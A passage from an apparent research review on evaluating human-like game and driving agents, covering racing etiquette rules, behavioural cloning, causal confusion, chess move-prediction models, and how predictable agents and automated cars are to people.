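*Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (Huang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) states two rules about blocking as exact conditions. The one-motion rule lets a defending driver move across only once to block an attacker. The enough-space rule forbids the defender from cutting in on a faster attacker who is already passing along the edge of the track.

In their definition, the defender is blocking if it is ahead and the cars' sideways positions differ by no more than one car width. The defender breaks the one-motion rule if there are four successive moments at which it isn't blocking, is blocking, isn't blocking, and is blocking again. It breaks the enough-space rule if it starts blocking after a moment when all of these were true:

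- it wasn't blocking
- the attacker was more than 1.5 metres per second faster
- the attacker was within one car width of the track's edge.

These conditions are easy to check, but they sometimes flag drivers whom a steward would immediately clear. If the defender drives straight while the attacker weaves behind it, the defender's status changes from not blocking to blocking and back, so the defender breaks the one-motion rule without turning the wheel. The definition also has no distance limit, so a car 200 metres ahead can count as blocking. This hardly matters in six-second simulations where the cars start close together, but it would matter over a full race.

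Huang and colleagues built the rules into a planner, a program that searches through possible moves and chooses a path. The defender lost points for breaking a rule. They simulated two cars from 50 starting positions on a straight and 50 at a corner, varying which car's planner accounted for the rules. These are the results for the one-motion rule on the straight.

| Who knew the rule | Defender's violation rate | Attacker's average final lead |
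|---|---|---|
| Neither driver | 4% | −2.1 m |
| Attacker only | 94% | −2.1 m |
| Defender only | 0% | −2.1 m |
| Both drivers | 0% | 4.3 m |

The defender never broke the rule when it was given the rule. That is unsurprising, since the same formula supplied the penalty and the score, and no steward checked the result. When neither agent was given the rule, the defender rarely broke it, because the attacker didn't try again after the first block. When only the attacker was given the rule, it tried again on the other side, and the defender blocked again and broke the rule in nearly every case.

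An agent can have a clean record because nobody has given it a reason to misbehave, so a test of etiquette needs opponents who attempt difficult passes and defend hard. The defender's etiquette also helped the attacker only if the attacker knew about it, much as a hint in Hanabi helps only a partner who shares the convention.

### What imitation might add or spoil

Behavioural cloning would avoid one of Sony AI's main difficulties, because it doesn't require anyone to define a foul or assign blame. If experienced drivers leave room on the inside of a corner, or slow down to give a place back after accidentally shoving another car, a clone might learn these courtesies, and others that nobody had thought to write down, from recordings alone.

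Recordings of human driving also include fouls, so an agent that imitates them accurately can still behave in unwelcome ways. Even the champions who raced against GT Sophy received penalties, although they knew stewards were watching. If, for example, drivers shove an opponent in 2% of closely fought corners, a clone that matched them perfectly would have about a 45% chance of shoving someone at least once in a race with 30 such corners.

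Researchers could drop races with steward penalties from the training data, but unpunished rude driving would remain. They would also lose examples of close racing, including how good drivers recover after someone hits them. They could instead clone human driving first and then add collision penalties in reinforcement learning, but they would again have to choose the penalties, which was a problem in developing GT Sophy.

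A clone might also match the human rate of rude moves but make them in the wrong circumstances. Some people might shove only a driver who has just shoved them. A policy whose only input is the cars' current positions has no record of the earlier shove, so it might shove a driver who did nothing to it. The cloned Hanabi player made a similar error when it copied a risky kind of play without learning when people use it.

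The choice of reference population matters a good deal when judging sportsmanship. Championship drivers know that stewards will review their conduct, while strangers in an online race may never meet again. An agent that accurately imitates the online drivers could therefore be a very unsporting opponent.

### Manners in other games and on the road

The studies of other games described earlier hardly tested manners. The people who ranked *Counter-Strike* bots judged how the bots moved, not whether they were considerate teammates. In a shooter, for example, a player with nearly full health might take the last health pack in front of a badly hurt partner. This breaks no rule, and the player's total number of health packs could be normal. Only someone who knew both players' condition would notice the problem, and most games have no equivalent of a racing steward to judge it.

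Driving studies provide a little more evidence. In Liang's simulation, left-turning cars failed to give way only near the end of a minute, so a short clip could have missed the problem. Cornelisse and colleagues describe their policy trained with some human data as more considerate, which suggests that human data can improve an agent's manners. But that data came from expert drivers, who may well be more polite than the average motorist.

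The gap after a merge has the same problem as contact time, because polite and rude merges can leave the same gap. Suppose two cars each join a motorway 1.5 seconds ahead of the car behind. In one case, the driver behind saw the car coming and eased off to let it in. In the other, the car barged in and the driver behind had to brake hard. A better measure would include how hard the driver behind had to brake and whether that driver had already begun to make room.

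Simulated traffic is a poor place to measure driving etiquette because neither replayed nor rule-based drivers take offence, so an agent could learn to push in front of the rule-based ones without consequence. Etiquette also varies by place, so the judges should know the local customs. Where two lanes become one, for example, some drivers see merging at the last moment as sensible and others see it as jumping the queue.

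### Making the test repeatable

Stewards' rulings in a live race are hard to reproduce, because the race happens only once and the stewards may know which cars are agents. A researcher could instead collect replays of many races and ask several stewards to judge them independently. The replays should hide the drivers' names and make all the cars look the same. They should also continue for several seconds after any contact, since stewards consider its consequences.

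The set of replays should include incidents between two people, between a person and an agent, and between two agents. It also needs close passes without contact, or the stewards would see only collisions and miss unfair blocking that doesn't cause one. For each replay, they would say who was at fault, if anyone, and whether the incident deserved no action, a warning or a penalty.

Hiding the drivers' names may not be enough to keep stewards from recognizing the agents. GT Sophy changed its controls ten times a second, and its inputs in a corner were visibly less smooth than a human champion's, so the replays shouldn't show the steering and pedals. After the stewards give their rulings, the researcher could also ask them to guess which drivers were agents. If they guessed much better than chance, the blinding would have failed.

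How much stewards agree matters as much as their average verdict. Ma and colleagues provide a comparison, although their judges were not stewards. Ten people familiar with *Gran Turismo 7* watched pairs of runs without knowing which agents had produced them, and chose the run that better followed the instruction to win with good sportsmanship. They agreed with one another 78.5% of the time. A vision-language model, which can process both images and text, agreed with them 74.1% of the time when given both video and driving data, but only 63.0% with video alone. The judges were weighing speed and sportsmanship together, so these figures don't measure agreement on etiquette alone.

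Raw agreement can also be misleading when penalties are rare. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With two equally popular answers, chance agreement is 50%, so agreement of 78.5% gives a kappa of 0.57. Two stewards who each penalized 10% of incidents, chosen independently at random, would agree 82% of the time, because 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82. If two stewards with the same penalty rate agreed 88% of the time, kappa would be only 0.33, so their agreement about which incidents deserve a penalty would be much weaker than in the first example, despite the higher raw figure.

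The test would need far more encounters than the two public events provided. If stewards penalised people in 1% of close encounters and an agent in 2%, a study would need about 2,300 independent encounters for people and the same number for the agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Stewards couldn't easily review all of those several times, but they could review every contact, sharp swerve and sudden braking, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how many fouls the selection had missed.

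## Whether human-like behaviour shows a human-like decision process

Researchers use judges, classifiers, game statistics and stewards to assess what an agent does. But people who call an agent human-like often also mean something about how it decides, for example that it brakes because there is a pedestrian ahead. The usual argument is that if an agent and people act alike in a great many situations, similar processes probably produce their behaviour.

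The claim worth testing is that the agent responds to the same features of a situation as people do and goes through similar steps before it acts. This does not require a graphics card to work like a brain at the level of individual cells.

### A table that behaves like a person

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against inferring a system's internal process from its behaviour. He imagined a machine built to pass an hour-long typed Turing test. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour, so programmers could in principle list every one in which the machine's side is sensible. At each turn, the machine would find a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and type the next line. It would converse sensibly, but only by looking up its replies. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour,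 and not just on the behaviour.

A table can reproduce any finite record of play or driving by listing each recorded history with the action the person took next. UT^2, one of the BotPrize winners, did something like this on a small scale when it got stuck and replayed a path that a person had once taken.

The standard reply is that no real agent could be a lookup table. A chess player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so a table covering every game up to 40 moves a side would need about 30⁸⁰, or 10¹¹⁸, rows, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Real chess models are far smaller. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) trained a network with 23 million parameters on about a billion positions. Even at 32 bits per parameter, the network can store less than one bit per training position, but recording one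 of 30 moves takes about five. Its top-ranked move still matched the human player's in 56% of positions from games played after the training data ended.

Block anticipated the objection about size and answered that his argument concerned what behaviour can prove in principle. The objection is still a good one for actual agents, because a compact model that handles new positions must have learned some general rule.

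The rule an agent learns need not be the one people use. A pupil can multiply two numbers digit by digit, while a program can do it by adding their logarithms. Both methods are compact, work on new numbers, and usually give the same answer. They differ mainly in their mistakes, because the pupil sometimes forgets to carry and the program makes rounding errors.

The chess model Allie shows that a learned rule can be general without being quite the expected one. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained it on 91 million online games and tested whether its top-ranked move was legal. The move was legal 100.0% of the time in games between people and 99.9% of the time in games made of random moves, but only 96.6% of the time when the king was in check in the random games. The model was not simply looking up memorised positions, because a lookup table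 would not contain most of the random ones. However, the drop suggests that it had not fully learned the rule for check, which a player who properly understood it would apply just as reliably in unusual positions.

### How well chess models predict people

Chess is a good place to study the problem because researchers have records of billions of human moves, with the player's rating and often the time left on the clock. The usual measure is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a model's most probable move is the one the person played.

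In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) introduced Maia, a set of chess models, one for each band of player ratings. They tested the models on about 500,000 positions per band, leaving out opening moves and moves made with under 30 seconds left. The Maia models they list reached peak accuracies of 50.8% to 52.9% at predicting the human player's move. Leela, an engine that learned through self-play, reached at most 46%, and the conventional engine Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of moves.

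Chess websites often create easier opponents by limiting how far ahead Stockfish searches, but this did not make its moves more like a human's. The strongest versions best predicted the moves of players at almost every level. A weakened engine can therefore win and lose as often as a beginner while choosing different moves.

Maia picks its move directly from the network, without searching ahead. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small tree search, which tries out moves and possible replies before choosing, accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. This may be because the search favours winning moves and so corrects mistakes that people make. People could make those mistakes while looking ahead, so the drop doesn't show that they play without doing so.

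Later results also count against that conclusion. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compares several models on the same 884,049 positions from fast online games. One is Maia-2 (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024), which replaced the separate Maia models with one network that takes both players' ratings as input.

| Model | Input | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest rating band | Board | 92 million in total | 51.6% |
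| Maia-2 | Current board | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Game in written notation | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | Current and past boards | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Allie | List of moves | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | List of moves | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, largest version | Current and past boards | 79 million | 57.1% |

Search did not make Allie's predictions less accurate, and it improved them for players rated 2300 and above. The drop in Maia's accuracy with search therefore depended on the kind of search and the players, so it can't show whether people look ahead.

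Maia doesn't search in the sense that the program around its network runs no search, but the network itself may still look ahead. Monroe and colleagues mention work by Jenner and others, who found evidence of learned planning inside a Leela network.

The results in the table make it hard to infer a model's decision process from its accuracy. GPT-3.5, a general language model that read games as text, predicted people's moves better than Maia did. The smallest Maia-3 nearly matched Allie with about a seventieth of the parameters and a different kind of input. These models probably don't all work the same way, and if they don't, they can't all work as people do.

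The highest possible move-matching score is also low, because people choose different moves in the same position. If 60% of players choose move A in some position and 40% choose move B, always predicting A is right 60% of the time. An agent that chose A and B exactly as often as people do would match a randomly chosen player only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. An agent that always plays the most popular move therefore scores higher than one that reproduces the variety of human play.

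### Thinking time, resignation and the clock

Allie also predicts how long a person will think and when they will resign. Its predicted thinking times correlated with the real ones at 0.697, so a straight-line fit accounts for about 49% of the variation. It resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the person did, and in 0.1% of those where the person played on.

Psychologists often treat reaction times as evidence of process, because a decision that needs more steps usually takes longer. Allie's thinking times, however, come from a separate output of the network trained to predict how many seconds human players took, and the network does the same amount of calculation whether it predicts one second or thirty. Matching human thinking times in this way is therefore another similarity in behaviour, not evidence of a similar decision process.

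Zhang and colleagues also made the amount of search proportional to the predicted human thinking time, so Allie searched more where a person was expected to think longer. Against opponents rated about 2500, this version performed at 2528, compared with 2318 for a version that spread the same total search evenly. Both versions matched 55.9% of human moves, so distributing search this way made Allie stronger without making its choices more human-like, at least by this measure. An agent that searched longest where people think longest, despite never having seen any thinking times, would be stronger evidence of a human-like decision process.

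Two models from 2026 take the clock as an input. *Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) combined clock pressure with the last 20 moves and reached 55.23% on medium-length games, which isn't comparable with the figures in the table. Dziwniel and Lu ran a more informative experiment, in which they trained two networks the same way except that one received no information about time.

Including the clock raised accuracy by only 0.7 points overall, but by 2.5 points when players had less than 5% of their starting time left. In those positions, people blundered on 11.6% of moves, the network with the clock on 11.4%, and the network without it on 9.5%. When the researchers kept the boards the same but changed the clock inputs to show plenty of time and a comfortable pace of play, the blunder rate of the network with the clock fell to 9.0%.

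This shows that the time inputs affect the network's mistakes, but not that the network blunders for the same reason people do. A hurried player has less time to calculate, while the network performs the same calculation however much time is left and has learned what hurried play looks like.

There is also no human figure to compare with the 9.0%, because nobody gave the same players more time in the same positions. Some of the effect the network learned may not come from time pressure. Players are often short of time because they found the game difficult, so a low clock may partly identify players who were already struggling.

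### Braking because the brake light is on

Causal confusion is when a policy relies on something that accompanies people's actions but doesn't cause them, like the brake light in the earlier example. Suppose a driving recording has 1,000 frames, and the driver brakes for 100 of them in a row because a pedestrian is crossing. A dashboard light comes on one frame after the driver starts braking and goes off one frame after the driver stops braking. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on will match the driver in 998 frames, all but the first frame of braking and the first frame after it ends. When the policy drives the car itself, it will never brake, because the light only comes on after braking has started.

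The mistake is to confuse observing that the light is on with switching it on. In the recording, the driver is braking in 99 of the 100 frames with the light on, so P(brake | light on) = 0.99. If a mechanic switched the light on at random moments, the driver would be braking in only about 10% of them, the same as at any other time. In causal notation, this is P(brake | do(light on)) = 0.1. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) uses the same distinction to explain why ordinary cloning fails here. Cloning learns P(brake | light on), but controlling the car requires P(brake | do(light on)).

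The example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), in which de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine also tested the effect. They added a small number to the screen of Atari games to show the previous action, then cloned policies with and without it. In *Pong*, the policy that saw the number predicted held-out demonstrations better but played worse. The demonstrations were synthetic, but they also cite an earlier experiment with cloned drivers in *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy that saw the car's past path predicted recorded driving better than one that didn't, but it drove only about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions.

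Their remedy was to train one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then find out which subset to trust. They chose the subset either by running the resulting policies and comparing their rewards, or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations. Both methods need information that is not in the recordings.

Games contain many such false cues. Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, describe a weapon in *Doom* that gives off a long blue flash. The flash appears in most frames where a player is firing, so a clone can learn to fire in response to it. The previous action is an especially common false cue, and *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls reliance on it the copycat problem. This problem may explain why Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki (2020),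 in *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning*, got worse results when they gave their agent past frames. It may also explain why the *Counter-Strike* bot MLMove played less like humans on most statistics when it was given its past states.

History can be a useful cue. It improved Maia's move-matching accuracy by about three percentage points, perhaps because earlier moves reveal a player's plan. But that accuracy, like the prediction score in the driving experiment, can't show whether a cue is useful or misleading.

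#### Does scale cure it?

In 2026, Yue and colleagues argued that larger models and more data reduce causal confusion. They began with a toy version of the braking problem. A small network saw whether there was an obstacle, whether the brake light was on from the previous step, and three random numbers. Its training data came from a driver who always braked for obstacles and never otherwise. They scored each network by

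c = log p(brake | obstacle, light off) − log p(brake | no obstacle, light on).

A policy that follows only the obstacle has a very high score, while a policy that follows only the light has a very low score. Deeper networks reached a good solution faster. A network with no hidden layers made no progress, even though a solution without hidden layers exists.

Yue and colleagues then trained game-playing models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters on between 6% and 100% of about 7,000 hours of human play. They couldn't list the true causes of every key press, so they instead measured how much the model's predictions changed when they replaced some frames with frames from other scenes in the same game and kept the record of past actions unchanged. If f is the original prediction and g is the prediction after the swap, the score is the sum of f(a) × ln[f(a)/g(a)]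 over all actions a. The score generally rose with model size and with data, except on the smallest dataset, which had 30 million frames.

This is decent evidence that the larger models rely more on the picture and less on copying earlier actions, but much weaker evidence that they use the right parts of the picture. The blue flash in *Doom* is on the screen, so a model that fires whenever it sees the flash would get a high score. The score for the large models has no penalty for this kind of shortcut, whereas the score in the toy problem penalised following the brake light.

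The new score also depends on how confident the model is. If swapping the frames reverses a model's preference between two actions, from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90%, the change is 1.76. If the probabilities go from 60% and 40% to 40% and 60%, it is only 0.08. So a larger model may score higher partly because its predictions are more confident. The four models are also not a very clean test of the toy result about depth, since the 600-million-parameter model has 9 layers and the 300-million one has 20.

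The toy problem is also easier than real play because the obstacle is always visible and predicts braking perfectly, while the light is wrong whenever braking starts or stops. With enough data, the model learns to rely on the obstacle because it is the better predictor. A person playing a game may act on a sound, a memory or a plan that the model's inputs don't contain. A false cue may then be the best predictor available, and more recordings of the same kind won't stop the model from relying on it.

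One of the team's own tests suggests a limit to what the models had learned about causes. In a *Quake* maze, a player has to press three red buttons to open a door. Without instructions, the models consistently failed to press all three. They succeeded much more often when given the text "press the red button". Yue and colleagues explain that missing a button is only a small departure from the recorded behaviour. A player who understood what the buttons were for would know that missing one keeps the door shut.

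### Changing one cue

The most direct way to test which features matter is to change one and keep everything else the same. For the braking example, a researcher could edit scenes to cover all four combinations of the pedestrian and the dashboard light being present or absent, then show the scenes to drivers and to the agent. These made-up figures give the probability of braking.

| | Human driver | Agent that follows the light |
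|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, light on | 99% | 99% |
| Pedestrian, light off | 99% | 1% |
| No pedestrian, light on | 1% | 99% |
| No pedestrian, light off | 1% | 1% |

The two differ only in the middle rows, but nearly all recorded frames belong to the first and last rows. A result would be some evidence of a shared process if changing a cue changed the agent's responses about as much as people's, both for cues that people use and for cues that they ignore.

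Researchers have mostly run this test on agents but not on people. Dziwniel and Lu, for example, changed the clock only for a network. Tang and colleagues changed the ratings they gave Maia-2 on a fixed set of positions. Changing the rating of the player to move altered the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, and changing the opponent's rating did so in up to 6%. That seems sensible, but nobody can give a person a different rating and ask them to play the same position afresh. Clocks, dashboard lights and muzzle flashes are much easier to change for both people and agents.

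Edited scenes can mislead if the edit makes them unlike the network's training data. A good control is an equally large edit that shouldn't affect the driving decision, such as changing the colour of a parked car.

The middle rows of the table also describe new situations, where cues that occurred together in the recordings no longer do. This happens when a bulb fails, or when the agent moves to a car with a different dashboard. An agent that based its braking on the pedestrian will still brake for one, but an agent that relied on the light won't.

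### Comparing errors case by case

Two players can make the same number of mistakes but in different positions. Suppose a person and an agent each blunder in 10% of positions. If their blunders are unrelated, both will blunder in about 1% of positions. If half of the agent's blunders fall where the person also blunders, both blunder in 5%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0 in the first case and 0.44 in the second.

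Dziwniel and Lu's study found similar overall rates, 11.4% and 11.6%, which can't settle whether the decision process is human-like. Maia provides some evidence about individual decisions. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that it was nearly always better than Leela at predicting the exact move a person played, even when that move was a blunder, but all the models predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones.

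Shared errors have simpler explanations than a shared decision process. Some positions are hard for everyone, so a fair comparison needs an engine of similar strength that didn't learn from people. It also needs a human baseline, which should be possible because hundreds of people have faced some popular positions. Training also rewards a clone for reproducing human mistakes, so shared mistakes are expected in familiar positions.

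An agent probably has a human-like decision process if it makes the same mistakes as people in kinds of position that were missing from its training data, and makes them more often than the equally strong engine does. For example, if people overlook long backward knight moves, an agent with a similar process should also overlook them in an unfamiliar chess variant. An agent that had only learned which mistakes are common in which standard positions would make different mistakes there. The cloned Hanabi player took risks at the wrong times, which suggests that an agent can imitate human behaviour without learning the process behind it.

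### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also examine what a network represents as it makes a decision. A common tool is the linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal values that a researcher fits to predict a concept. Tang and colleagues applied probes to Maia-2 before and after the part of the network that takes account of players' ratings. After that part, the probes recovered Stockfish's overall evaluation of the board more accurately when Maia-2 was set to a higher rating. Simple facts, such as whether a player still had both bishops, were about as easy to recover at every rating.

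Tang and colleagues point out that this fits what we know about chess players, since stronger players judge positions better and players of all levels can count bishops. But they didn't measure the same concepts in people. A probe also shows only that the information is present in the network, which might not use it. To test this, researchers have to alter the internal representation and see whether the chosen move changes accordingly. Maia-3 should make this test easier because its design ties internal values to individual squares.

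Researchers can also interfere with a process by removing one of its steps. *Reason to Play* (2026), which compares reasoning models with people learning new games, tested eight models with and without the reasoning they had written at earlier steps. The best model's solve rate was 65% with this reasoning, and no model exceeded 31% without it. The written reasoning evidently contributed to performance. Showing whether people work through similar steps would require evidence from people, such as eye movements, brain recordings or what they say as they think aloud.

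Good evidence that a driving agent shares a human decision process would be an internal estimate of where the pedestrian is heading that forms before the agent brakes. Altering only that estimate should change the agent's braking the way a person's braking changes when a pedestrian actually changes direction. Such an agent could cope with a pedestrian in an unfamiliar costume or on an unfamiliar kind of road. A network that instead stored many familiar pictures of people at crossings might brake just as well in every recorded scene but fail in unusual ones, as Allie sometimes did with check.

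## Whether people can predict a human-like agent

An agent can make each choice exactly as often as people do and still be hard to predict. If 70% of drivers yield at a junction and an agent yields at random 70% of the time, even the best prediction, that it will yield, is wrong in 30% of encounters. Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because nothing in the scene determines what it will do.

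The human drivers may be much easier to predict than the agent. Suppose they always yield when the other car reaches the junction first, which happens in 70% of encounters, and never yield otherwise. An observer who knows this can predict them perfectly. Suppose the agent also yields in 70% of encounters, but regardless of which car arrives first. The observer who applies the human rule to the agent will be right in only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of encounters, while someone who always predicts "yield" will be right in 70%.

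An agent that always yielded would be perfectly predictable, but it wouldn't match the human drivers.

### Scoring forecasts

In a forecasting test, observers watch an agent up to some moment and predict what it will do next. Their accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. If they give probabilities, researchers can also check calibration, which means that events given a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time. Calibration isn't enough on its own. If an event happens in 70% of encounters at a junction, an observer who says 70% every time is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished one encounter from another.

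The Brier score takes account of both. It is the squared difference between the forecast q and the outcome, which is 1 if the agent yields and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the agent's true probability of yielding is p, the average score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the observer's error. The second comes from the agent's randomness, and no observer can reduce it. At the junction, the second term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so an observer who says 70% scores 0.21 and one who says 100% scores 0.30.

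*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calculates the same 0.21 for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. It defines unpredictability as the best average score any forecaster in a given family can achieve, so the result depends on the forecasters as well as the agent. In its driving example, six imaginary systems perform equally well on average. One does better or worse depending on how winding the road is, so a forecaster can predict its performance from that alone. Two others follow no simple pattern. The paper is mainly about predicting outcomes such as a safe arrival, which may be all a passenger needs, but a driver waiting to cross needs to know what the car will do in the next two seconds.

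A prediction score is hard to interpret without a human comparison. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), people watched recorded matches between human players and predicted the next move at early, middle and late points. The researchers pooled the predictions and calculated the average log probability they gave to the move actually played. Repeating this with an agent's moves from the same positions would show whether the agent is harder to predict than a person. The two tests also need the same number of options. One question in *CausalXRL* (2026) asks people to pick a strategy-game agent's next plan from eight options, so random guessing is right 12.5% of the time, compared with 25% for a question with four options.

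### Why resemblance might help

Observers of a human-like agent may be able to reuse what they know about people. Ying and colleagues expect this to make such agents easier to predict, and add that a predictable partner also takes less mental effort to work with. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* that an observer can predict someone who steps onto a pedestrian crossing by knowing what people do at crossings, without knowing where that person is going.

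Jha and colleagues had ten people act out ten simple routines in a grid world, such as patrolling the walls or carrying coloured blocks to a corner. Another 25 people watched 20 steps of a player's behaviour and predicted the next five actions. A further study replaced the human players with programs that followed the routines exactly. People predicted the human players best when the player had an obvious goal, which fits the idea that they work out what someone wants and use that to predict what the person will do.

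Human variation can also make behaviour harder to predict. The researchers built an automatic forecaster that uses a language model to write short programs that might explain a player's past actions, then gives more weight to the programs that fit. Its best accuracy over several steps was 52% for the exact routines and 33% for people acting them out, compared with 17% for random guessing among the six actions. Some of the difference probably arose because people interpreted the instructions differently. Even so, an agent that faithfully copied the human players would presumably be harder for this forecaster to predict than one that followed the script.

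### Forecasting a game agent

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested how well 124 people without AI training could predict an agent's choices in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent had to attack one of four objects. Participants predicted which one, then saw the agent's choice. Some also saw explanations of the choice, such as the rewards the agent expected from each option.

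For four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the people who received no explanations predicted the agent's action correctly. For some others, no group did better than random guessing. In one of these, the agent attacked an enemy fort while an enemy tank was threatening a friendly object. More than three-quarters of the participants got this wrong, and many expected the agent to attack the tank because it was weak or because it threatened the friendly object. Accuracy didn't improve over the session, although 14 decisions may be too few for people to learn much.

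The agent always chose the action with the highest estimated value. Its choices therefore involved no randomness, so the second term of the Brier formula was zero and all the error came from the observers. Their mistakes followed sensible human priorities, so an agent that shared those priorities would probably have been easier to predict. This is only indirect evidence that resembling humans makes an agent more predictable, because the agent learned by reinforcement learning and the study did not compare it with a human or cloned player.

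Forecasters with access to an agent's internals can also use those to predict its actions. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that the plans of agents that plan explicitly were much more useful for forecasting than the neuron activations of other agents. A plain cloned policy has no explicit plan, though its developer can see the probability of each next action, which other drivers on the road can't.

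### Expecting a person and getting an agent

Resemblance to human behaviour could also mislead people. If a car edges forward, waits and pulls away like a careful driver, a pedestrian may assume it also has a careful driver's judgement. The simulated cars that turned left into oncoming traffic had first waited sensibly for most of a minute, so an observer would have had good reason to expect them to keep waiting.

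Observers readily assume more lies behind an agent's behaviour than they can see. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people who watched agents learning described them as having goals and knowledge and as weighing their options. The researchers suggest that these people may have credited the agents with more deliberate strategy than they had.

The best measurements of this kind of mistake come from studies of language models. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) asked people to make economic choices involving risk, patience, generosity and strategy, then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf, with a bonus for accurate predictions. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. People predicted other people's choices much better than they predicted GPT-4o's. Their predictions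 of GPT-4o also leaned towards their own choices, and experience with AI didn't make them noticeably more accurate.

He and colleagues model a person's prediction as

ρa + (1 − ρ)ā + rb,

where a is the person's own choice, ā is the average human choice and b is how far the AI's choice is from that average. An accurate observer has ρ = 0 and r = 1. For example, suppose people give away 40 dollars on average and the AI gives 70, so b = 30. Someone who would give 50, with ρ = 0.3 and r = 0.2, predicts 15 + 28 + 6 = 49. That is a good guess about a person but 21 dollars too low for the AI.

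The same model implies that making an AI more like people can leave some users worse off, because they may hand over decisions they should have kept. But the experiment didn't compare more and less human-like systems, so it can't show that resemblance causes the mistake. It suggests that people assume by default that a system will choose as a human would, even when it doesn't.

Misplaced expectations about competence also matter. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of people predicting how a model would do on one question after seeing whether it got another right. When the stakes were high, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them. A person who answers a hard question well can probably handle easier ones, but the same inference isn't safe for a model.

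*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) comes closer to directly varying how human an agent seems. People exchanged messages with a human partner, an ordinary language model, or the same model instructed to seem human. They took the ordinary model for a person 12% of the time and the human-seeming one 59% of the time. The human-seeming model was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one at the shared task, but pairs of people were far more accurate than either.

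### Human drivers around automated cars

People can crash into an automated car when they misjudge what it will do. In May 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into cars from the robotaxi company Zoox. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024) describes two motorcyclists who hit Zoox cars that had braked suddenly in autonomous mode. According to the car-news site Carscoops, the agency was concerned that road users behind could not "reasonably anticipate or react to" such braking. The closing summary, NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), concludes that the cars contributed to four collisions. Their software could brake unnecessarily hard, sometimes because it had wrongly predicted a collision, so Zoox recalled it and fixed it with an update.

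These cases don't show that automated cars are generally harder to anticipate. Early reports suggested that other drivers ran into them more often, but newer figures for the largest fleet suggest the opposite. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. Per mile, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often, and Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often.

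Automated cars can look like frequent victims in rear-end crashes because their rate of hitting others falls more than their rate of being hit. If the first falls to 9% of the human rate and the second to 60%, the ratio between them is 0.15, compared with 1 for human drivers. In most of the remaining rear-end crashes, somebody will have hit the automated car, even though such crashes have become rarer. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found a similar ratio, 0.12, in more severe rear-end crashes across all US operators.

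Jang considers whether abrupt braking might cause some of these crashes and finds no sign of it, because automated cars were no more likely than human-driven ones to be stationary at impact. That check is not very sensitive, since a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when the driver behind hits it. The lower rate in Teoh and colleagues' study is better evidence, but it doesn't directly measure how well drivers predict what the cars will do. The rate could also be lower because Waymo's cars brake more gently or because drivers leave more room behind them.

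Drivers treat a car differently if they think it is automated. In *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions* (Jenness, Benedick and colleagues, 2026), a researcher drove the same car on Maryland highways in 2019 with and without "self-driving" signs. Other drivers stared at it more when it had the signs, and took 5.5 to 6 seconds to pass it instead of about 4.5. Tailgating and cutting in didn't differ significantly. An unmarked automated car that drives like a person gives other drivers no such reason to be careful, which is fine only if they can safely treat it like a human-driven car.

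*Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) provides the closest road evidence that resemblance helps. It measured how hard drivers would have to brake to avoid a collision. The average for encounters between human drivers and Waymo cars was close to the average for two human drivers, while Lyft's automated cars had to brake harder when following human drivers. The paper suggests that Waymo's style was more compatible with human driving. That may be right, but the two companies' cars can differ in many other ways, and nobody asked the human drivers what they expected.

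### Motion that reveals an intention

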